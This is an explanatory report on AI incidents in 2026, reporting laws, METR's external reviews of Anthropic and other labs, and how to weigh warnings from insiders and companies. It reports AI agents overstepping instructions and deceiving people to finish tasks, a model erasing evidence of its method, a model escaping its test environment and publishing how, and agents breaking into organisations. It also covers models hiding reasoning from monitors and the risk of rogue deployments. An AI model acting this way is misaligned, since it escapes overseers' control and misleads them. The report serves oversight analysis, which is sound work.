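| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 20 July | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
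| OpenAI, Medicare | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | After 19 September |

Some of this summer's cases may share a cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* links breaches at three laboratories to a single vendor. If one vendor's mistake caused several cases, they are weaker evidence about the models than the same number of unconnected cases would be.

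These delays include both the time a company takes to discover an incident and the time it then takes to report it. Anthropic took months to discover its incidents but only three days to start notifying the victims. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach within eight weeks, then took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Better monitoring would shorten the first part of the delay, while the second depends on what a company chooses or is required to do. In July 2026, Xbow, a company whose AI agents test clients' security, disclosed an incident from seven months earlier, Axios reports. The company had forgotten to switch on its safeguards during a laboratory test, and its agent broke into a system and stole login details.

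### What the law requires

The table covers only incidents that became public. The American think tank CNAS (2026) warns that companies may not always report even the incidents they identify. The EU and California now have laws that require companies to report some incidents.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which broadly means the most capable models on the European market. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

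- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a deadline in days for reporting serious incidents, but the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

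| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
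| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, all narrow. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of a model's weights and the other from loss of control over a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

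No published account of the 2026 intrusions mentions a death or an injury, so a company could argue that SB 53 didn't oblige it to report any of them. Prosecutors might reply that OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but they would still have to show deception and an increased risk of catastrophe. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face case better. The AI Act's duties cover models on the EU market, so it is less clear how they apply to the model that did most of the damage there, an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

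Even when a report is required, someone has to be able to check it. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face breach. They add that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it by then had done so with OpenAI's consent.

The deadlines also start only when the developer finds out about the incident. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, and the EU code counts from the day a company learns that its model was involved. For Anthropic's earliest incident, either period would have started in August, about seven months after the break-in.

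## What outside reviewers concluded about models already in use

Reporting laws apply only after something has gone wrong, but some AI companies invite outsiders to examine their models and records before then. METR has done several of these reviews. In an early one, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted assessment and a draft critique of it by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

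Three of METR's 2026 assessments cover models that companies were already using, mostly internally. METR saw much more evidence for some than for others, which affects how much readers can rely on its conclusions.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent might start copies of itself on company computers and have them work on something nobody had asked for.

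Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public details it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies at regular intervals, so that it would also cover models that are never released.

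METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, all of which a rogue deployment needs. Means are the harmful actions the agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives results from the six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges that METR used to assess agents' means. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a lasting secret operation would need.

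To assess motive, METR relied mainly on real incidents, including the 44 it has documented. It charted how far each agent had knowingly overstepped and what the agent had done to avoid detection. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes a case in which an OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use certain software, then inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task, or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The evidence of motive therefore mostly shows agents cheating on tasks. An agent might start a rogue deployment as a shortcut to finishing a task, but that is a weaker motive than wanting to escape control.

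The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality and could be fooled.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. This doesn't mean that any agent had started one. METR also concluded that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months.

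The events of July only partly fit METR's forecast. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had started the agents for a test, so this wasn't clearly a rogue deployment. The incident also doesn't show whether the agents could have survived a determined search, because nobody at OpenAI was looking for the attack while it happened.

### Had Claude doubled the pace of research?

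In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models. One section covers the risk of AI automating AI research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains this worry, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). If AI does more of the research, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of it, and each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next one.

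Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. A forum post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Before reaching that point, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it didn't believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It rated the risk of catastrophe as low, though ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that it was less confident than before because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

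METR had already criticised Anthropic's previous argument on this subject, from February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the argument rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only this evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned since the model's release, including from METR's own tests.

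METR had far more information for its review of the August report. Over about 11 weeks, it saw a private version of the report and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

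Much of the evidence comes from a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this number has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR's best guess was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

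The faster pace could have had causes other than AI. METR was confident that the reason was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. According to Rodriguez, METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

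In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model gave a much larger figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR had warned in its review of the February report that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Even an accurate answer wouldn't mean the company's research was moving 12 times as fast. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The whole job then takes about 54% as long as before, so research moves only about 1.8 times as fast.

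### Why the threshold is hard to call

If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of doubling it. At the top of METR's range, AI alone would have raised the pace to 2.6 times that level.

But Anthropic's definition compares the present pace of progress with the pace before AI assistance, and AI was presumably already helping somewhat before October 2025. Suppose that help had made research 15% faster than it would have been without AI. That speedup and AI's share of the later increase would together make research about 2.07 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is just over the threshold. A small disagreement about the baseline is therefore enough to change whether the threshold is met.

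These figures are for October, but the dispute is about the models of 15 July. METR thought AI's contribution had grown over time, so it was probably smaller in July. METR also said it might be overstating the acceleration, which could be limited to well-specified tasks. "Plausible" seems about right. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

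*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the chart and finds that a more modest reading also fits the data quite well, with a jump when the first Mythos model arrived and then growth 1.63 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase in growth rate, it would have raised the pace to only about 1.5 times the old one. METR rejects the idea that there was *only* a jump, but this reading also includes a lasting acceleration.

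Even if Anthropic had crossed the threshold, the risk could still have been low. The threshold is an early warning that stronger protections should be in place, and a catastrophe would require much more than faster research. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which METR took to mean that AI could do so soon. METR also saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress within the next 12 months, though it said it might have missed some.

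The low rating applies only to the July models. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic had finished training two more, called Model 3 and Model 4 in the study. If the pace of progress had doubled, the models improved as much during METR's 11 weeks of work as they previously would have in 22 weeks.

METR also said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He didn't say whether the July models had crossed the threshold, but he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including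 where it stood in relation to its policy.

### The argument about misalignment

The August report also assesses the risk that Claude causes a catastrophe by acting on aims nobody intended. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. Its most important distinction is between two kinds of severe misalignment, and nobody has found either kind. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in some situations, while pervasive misalignment is present across the model's behaviour.

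Anthropic considers undiscovered pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but thinks that if it did exist, the company's safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards wouldn't prevent a catastrophe is 0.8%. If the 2% should have been 10%, that chance rises to 4%. The argument therefore depends heavily on Anthropic being right that this kind of misalignment is absent.

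Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking so: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It claims only that the second and third make the problem "somewhat unlikely". If Claude recognised tests more often than Anthropic thinks, that could undermine both the alignment tests and the apparent good record of earlier models at once. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument. The report also contains Claude's review of the assessment, which might catch mistakes in the reasoning but is hardly independent evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy.

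In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes in summary that METR agreed the risk is low but had doubts about Anthropic's methodology.

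With that access, reviewers can judge whether Anthropic's conclusion follows from the facts it presents, but they can't tell whether it has left out an important fact, including one it doesn't know about. For example, Anthropic's July search for break-ins missed the one from January. Even a careful check of the reasoning in the July account would have given no reason to suspect a fourth incident. METR's agreement that the misalignment risk is low is therefore weaker support than an equally favourable conclusion from a search of the records would be.

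### What the companies could keep out

| Assessment | What METR saw | The companies' rights | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Leave without public notice; redact their own non-public information | Some supporting details |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication; redact any part | Nothing |
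| Automated research review and companion study, November | Private report, internal data and staff interviews | Redact any non-public information | In the companion study, most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the strongest rights over the October review but redacted nothing from it. It redacted far more from the November study, for which it had shared much more confidential information. A broad veto can influence reviewers even if the company never uses it, because they know about it while they write. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

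A company that disliked its results could have withdrawn from the Frontier Risk Report before approving the use of its information, and readers would not have known that it had taken part. The published findings therefore cover only companies that chose to stay. All four named companies stayed even though the conclusion was unflattering, so the option to withdraw doesn't seem to have kept all unfavorable findings out of the report.

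The companies couldn't veto the Frontier Risk Report itself, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But METR acknowledges that needing good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A commenter on METR's post concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

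This dependence mostly pushes METR towards kinder conclusions, so there is reason to give its unfavourable findings somewhat more weight than its reassuring ones. METR may also be biased in the other direction, since its donors fund it to look for catastrophic risks. It doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access and free use of their models. Its result on the acceleration at Anthropic, at least, doesn't look predetermined, because thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration.

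The November redactions limited what readers could learn the most. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed material that it said could help other developers go faster, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would worsen the risks that worry METR. That argument is reasonable for withholding technical details from competitors, but weaker for withholding them from a regulator who could keep them secret. METR was free to share its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

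### What more access would change

Access to unreleased models has already changed one conclusion about how fast capabilities are growing. Including those models on the chart rules out the explanation that capabilities jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept growing at the old rate. With only the public models, thezvi notes, someone could still argue this, so an outsider who had tested every public Claude model perfectly could have missed the acceleration.

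Other researchers could check METR's estimate of AI's contribution if they saw the redacted evidence, but that might not settle the dispute over the threshold. METR says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain about how to combine it. A more direct test would randomly assign comparable research projects to teams with and without AI help and measure how much progress each team made. This test would still miss some of the effect if the teams without AI benefited from AI-assisted discoveries elsewhere in the company.

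The misalignment review would have benefited most from wider access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They could then test whether a model would have done something worse under slightly different conditions, and look for the training that had encouraged the behaviour. The same access would let reviewers directly test Anthropic's claim about undiscovered misalignment. For rogue deployments, it would be most useful to search the companies' internal records, which could show whether agents had started any and whether they were able to.

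### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to having "embedded evaluators" from outside organisations work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promises them access comparable to an employee's, which would let them observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. An evaluator present during training could notice a problem that reviewers of the company's risk reports would miss because the company never wrote it up.

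METR's three assessments were not part of this arrangement. McCandlish described the November study as separate work that had begun well before the arrangement, and Jurkovic and colleagues noted that they hadn't had the access it promises.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. The two companies had announced a wider partnership in December 2025, which includes a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could lose more than this one contract if it upset Anthropic, whereas METR mainly risks losing access. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would use their own funding. Anthropic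 wouldn't be paying these evaluators directly, but they would still depend on it for access.

The arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, funding and reporting. It is therefore unclear what embedded evaluators may tell the public if they find that a model in internal use has crossed a threshold.

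## How much weight warnings from insiders and companies deserve

Until outside evaluators can publish what they see, the public will mostly learn about internal models from employees who talk to reporters, employees who resign, and the companies themselves. A warning from any of them is stronger evidence the more likely they were to give it if the hazard was real than if it wasn't. If someone would have raised the alarm either way, their warning adds no evidence, however sincere they are.

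Five questions help in estimating the ratio:

- What could the speaker observe? Someone who ran a test knows more about the result than someone who heard about it at lunch.
- Is the claim specific enough to check? People have more reason to avoid a false claim if others can easily expose it.
- What does the speaker gain or lose? A warning that costs the speaker a job is more credible than one that helps to sell a product.
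- Do several speakers share one source? Ten people who read the same memo amount to one witness.
- Who stayed silent, and why? Silence is reassuring only if people who knew of a problem would have felt free to mention it.

An insider may be well placed to see problems but give few details about them. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026, when he left with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. His letter shows that a well-informed person was worried, but it gives outsiders very little to investigate.

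### Two warnings from insiders

Mills's *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report of 24 November 2026, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Seven weeks earlier, David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had just resigned from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

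| | Anonymous sources | Robinson |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Far weaker than the unreleased ones; no hidden hazard named | Today's systems need much more rigorous safety work; no hidden hazard named |
| Unreleased models | Hard or impossible to control in internal tests; some hide their reasoning | Loss of control worries him most, but is probably "a little ways out" |
| Company culture | Executives may put profits before safety | Too much haste and optimism, too little expertise from other fields |
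| Companies' replies | OpenAI has new safety requirements that could slow releases; Anthropic may hold models back even at a cost | OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to |

Neither warning is much evidence that a public product has an undiscovered danger. The anonymous sources come closer to supporting the claim that companies have launched something dangerous internally, provided that the companies use these models for real work as well as testing them. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

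### What two dozen sources are worth

Someone "familiar with the internal debates" could have run the tests or only followed the arguments about them. Mills does cite people with direct knowledge of what releasing the models would mean, but cites them for their fear about what executives will choose, which is a prediction.

The number of sources is also less informative than it looks. Suppose the two companies employ 8,000 people and 5% of them, or 400, would be alarmed whatever the models were like. A persistent reporter could then find two dozen worried employees even if the models were harmless. Finding 24 alarmed employees in a random sample of 30 would be much stronger evidence.

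Colleagues also hear the same talks and read the same test results. Under the standard correction for grouped data, 24 witnesses whose judgements have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Matching accounts from employees of two rival companies would be better evidence, because they work with different models. But Mills attributes most of the claims to sources in general, so readers can't tell whether people at both companies described the same behaviour.

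A warning doesn't deserve more weight because other outlets repeat it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* and International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* both draw on the Axios report. The second also quotes Andrew Curran, an AI commentator who saw attitudes shift in June among people he knows at the laboratories, but those people may include some of Axios's sources.

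The report's most useful claim is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a deceptive cover story for human monitors. The claim is specific, and if true, it would undermine METR's earlier view, formed after examining internal models in February and March, that monitoring their reasoning was likely to work. An evaluator with access to the newer models could check the claim by comparing what they write with what they do and counting the mismatches.

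The sources had something to lose, since employees who leak can be dismissed, and any who own shares in their company may lose money if the warning alarms investors. International Business Times UK notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price in early trading on the day of the report, although the timing alone doesn't show that the report caused the fall. These risks make it less likely that people spoke up on a whim. But anonymity reduces the risks and makes it harder for readers to judge who is speaking. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. Named testimony to Congress would let lawmakers ask each employee what they had seen for themselves.

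### What Robinson could see

Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. thezvi says he was also the lead writer of the safety report on GPT-6 Astra. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* says he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. His account is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI prepares its launches than of what happens inside its models.

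He mainly objects to OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, where one person's mistake can't cause a disaster because other protections remain. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience in keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. OpenAI could have answered by saying how many such people it employs. Instead, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, it said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its real-time monitoring, which may be good measures but don't show that he was wrong.

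Other people with experience of OpenAI disagree about the practice he criticised. In an exchange quoted by thezvi, Miles Brundage, a former employee, regretted having helped to popularise the term "iterative deployment". He accepted that companies should learn from use what they can't learn otherwise, but objected to shipping flaws they already know about. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the method had been a massive success, because if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage answered that people mean very different things by the term, and that he regrets its "giving license to sloppiness". The sycophantic GPT-4o update falls somewhere between learning from use and shipping a known flaw, because OpenAI learned from users how bad the problem was, but some of its testers had already felt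 that something was off.

Robinson's background makes his warning more informative. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said he had joined to build tools that would help people with their work. Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, said that Robinson hadn't arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk, and called the core of his critique correct. A person who changes his mind on the job has probably seen something that changed it, though that could include his colleagues' opinions. Talking Points Memo suspects that Robinson absorbed some of the company's assumptions.

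Some readers responded that anyone who leaves OpenAI or a similar company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. This would be useful to know, because people who still own shares have more to lose financially by criticising the company than people who have sold all of theirs. But it wouldn't show whether OpenAI employs enough safety engineers.

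His testimony is good evidence that the process for finding hazards is weaker than it should be. It supports the claim that nobody has shown the systems in use to be safe, but is only slight evidence that any particular system is dangerous.

### Why silence may not be reassuring

Thousands of employees have said nothing in public. Some presumably think the models are safe enough, and people who aren't worried seldom go to the press. Others may be afraid to speak. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Achiam agreed that researchers shouldn't be free to disclose every technical secret, but argued that the public needed to know what kind of information could justify a step as drastic as dismissal.

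From at least 2019 until the practice became public in 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, or lose shares they had already earned. Former employees' silence in those years was therefore very weak evidence that they had no concerns.

Suppose ten employees know about a hazard and each independently has a 5% chance of going public. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%.

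### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

Companies sometimes warn about their own models. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It declined to release the full version because of concerns about malicious use, mainly to produce convincing fake news. OpenAI published a version 8% of the size, then two larger ones, and the full model that November.

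Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who work on language had reacted mostly negatively, and that some claimed OpenAI was withholding the model only to generate media hype. VentureBeat pointed out that outsiders couldn't fully verify the results without the model, and EFF, a digital rights group, criticised unsupported hints of danger.

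Evidence arrived over the following months. In one survey, 72% of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, though a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. Terrorism researchers showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this could only apply to the smaller versions, since the largest had just come out. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* also found that the feared harms had never happened.

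The capability was therefore real, and OpenAI had overestimated the risk. Withholding the full model for nine months probably prevented very little harm. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and after November anyone could download the full model. The delay can explain a lack of harm in later years only if people used the time to build lasting defences. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too inaccurate to rely on alone, so some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

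A false alarm isn't necessarily a bad decision. If a company delays a release whenever it sees a 5% chance of serious harm, and its estimates are accurate, about 19 out of 20 such warnings will turn out to be false. OpenAI's nine-month delay of a research model did fairly little harm, but the decision would have been easier to judge afterwards if the company had published its estimate of the probability of serious harm.

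### Withholding Mythos Preview

Anthropic offered more evidence when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its examples of the model's hacking ability included a working attack that used a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The model's conduct also worried the company. According to Understanding AI, researchers asked an early version to break out of its test environment and send one of them a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

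Anthropic could gain from such a warning, because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how good it is. Suppose the prior probability that a model has a seriously dangerous ability is 10%. If companies announce a danger for 20% of the models that have one and 1% of those that don't, an announcement has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability to 69%. Critics who call the warning marketing are claiming that the rate of false announcements is higher than this. If the appeal of publicity raises that rate from 1% to 10%, the likelihood ratio is only 2 and the probability rises to 18%.

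Published evidence of a working attack answers much of the charge that a company is exaggerating, because a weak model couldn't produce one. But 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic couldn't safely publish their details. Outsiders could examine the published examples, but they had to rely largely on the company for the claim that there were "thousands" of flaws.

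Some independent support came from people who maintain or attack software for a living. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said AI-written security reports had suddenly gone from being obviously wrong to being ones developers had to take seriously. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek had argued in late March, before Anthropic's announcement, that AI agents would transform the search for software flaws. The Decoder cites both as confirmation of the trend. But if public models were already producing those reports, withholding Mythos Preview prevented less of the danger.

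Anthropic's precaution had a better chance of averting harm than OpenAI's. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It offered $100 million in free use, after which partners would have to pay. If this worked, attackers would find fewer flaws to exploit, and the warning would look exaggerated.

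To tell a successful warning from a false one, investigators could count the serious flaws that Glasswing partners fixed before a comparable model reached the public. They could also compare attacks on software the partners checked with attacks on similar software that nobody checked. If attackers with the new tools often broke into the unchecked software but seldom into the checked software, the precaution probably worked. If they rarely broke into either, the danger was probably smaller than Anthropic feared.

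### Admissions and reassurances

A single company statement can contain claims that deserve very different weight. When Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had broken into three organisations, Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* found it hard not to suspect marketing, partly because the company stressed that its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target. But Anthropic also admitted that Claude had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, which would make poor marketing. The admission that the break-ins happened has held up, but the more flattering explanation, that they were closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, lasted only until September.

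Reassurance deserves the same scrutiny as a warning. A developer knows more about its models than anyone else, but it loses sales if it says they are dangerous. If it would call 99% of its harmless models safe and also 95% of its hazardous ones, its statement that a model is safe has a likelihood ratio of 0.96 and would lower a 10% probability of a hazard only to 9.6%. OpenAI's assurance that it is "making sure" its models don't outgrow its ability to manage them is similarly weak evidence, because it contains no claim that could prove false on a particular day.

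More specific reassurances deserve more weight. OpenAI published forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour before the model's release, and several proved badly wrong. The accurate ones were informative because OpenAI had risked being publicly wrong. Anthropic limited its claim about Mythos Preview to what it could measure, calling it the company's best-aligned model on "essentially every dimension we can measure". That limit matters because Anthropic later found that pre-release tests had missed severe misalignment in other Claude models.

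Outside testers who depend on the developer for early access can have a reason to play down risks too. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed having a neutral board choose who gets access during a staged release, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without worrying about losing access.
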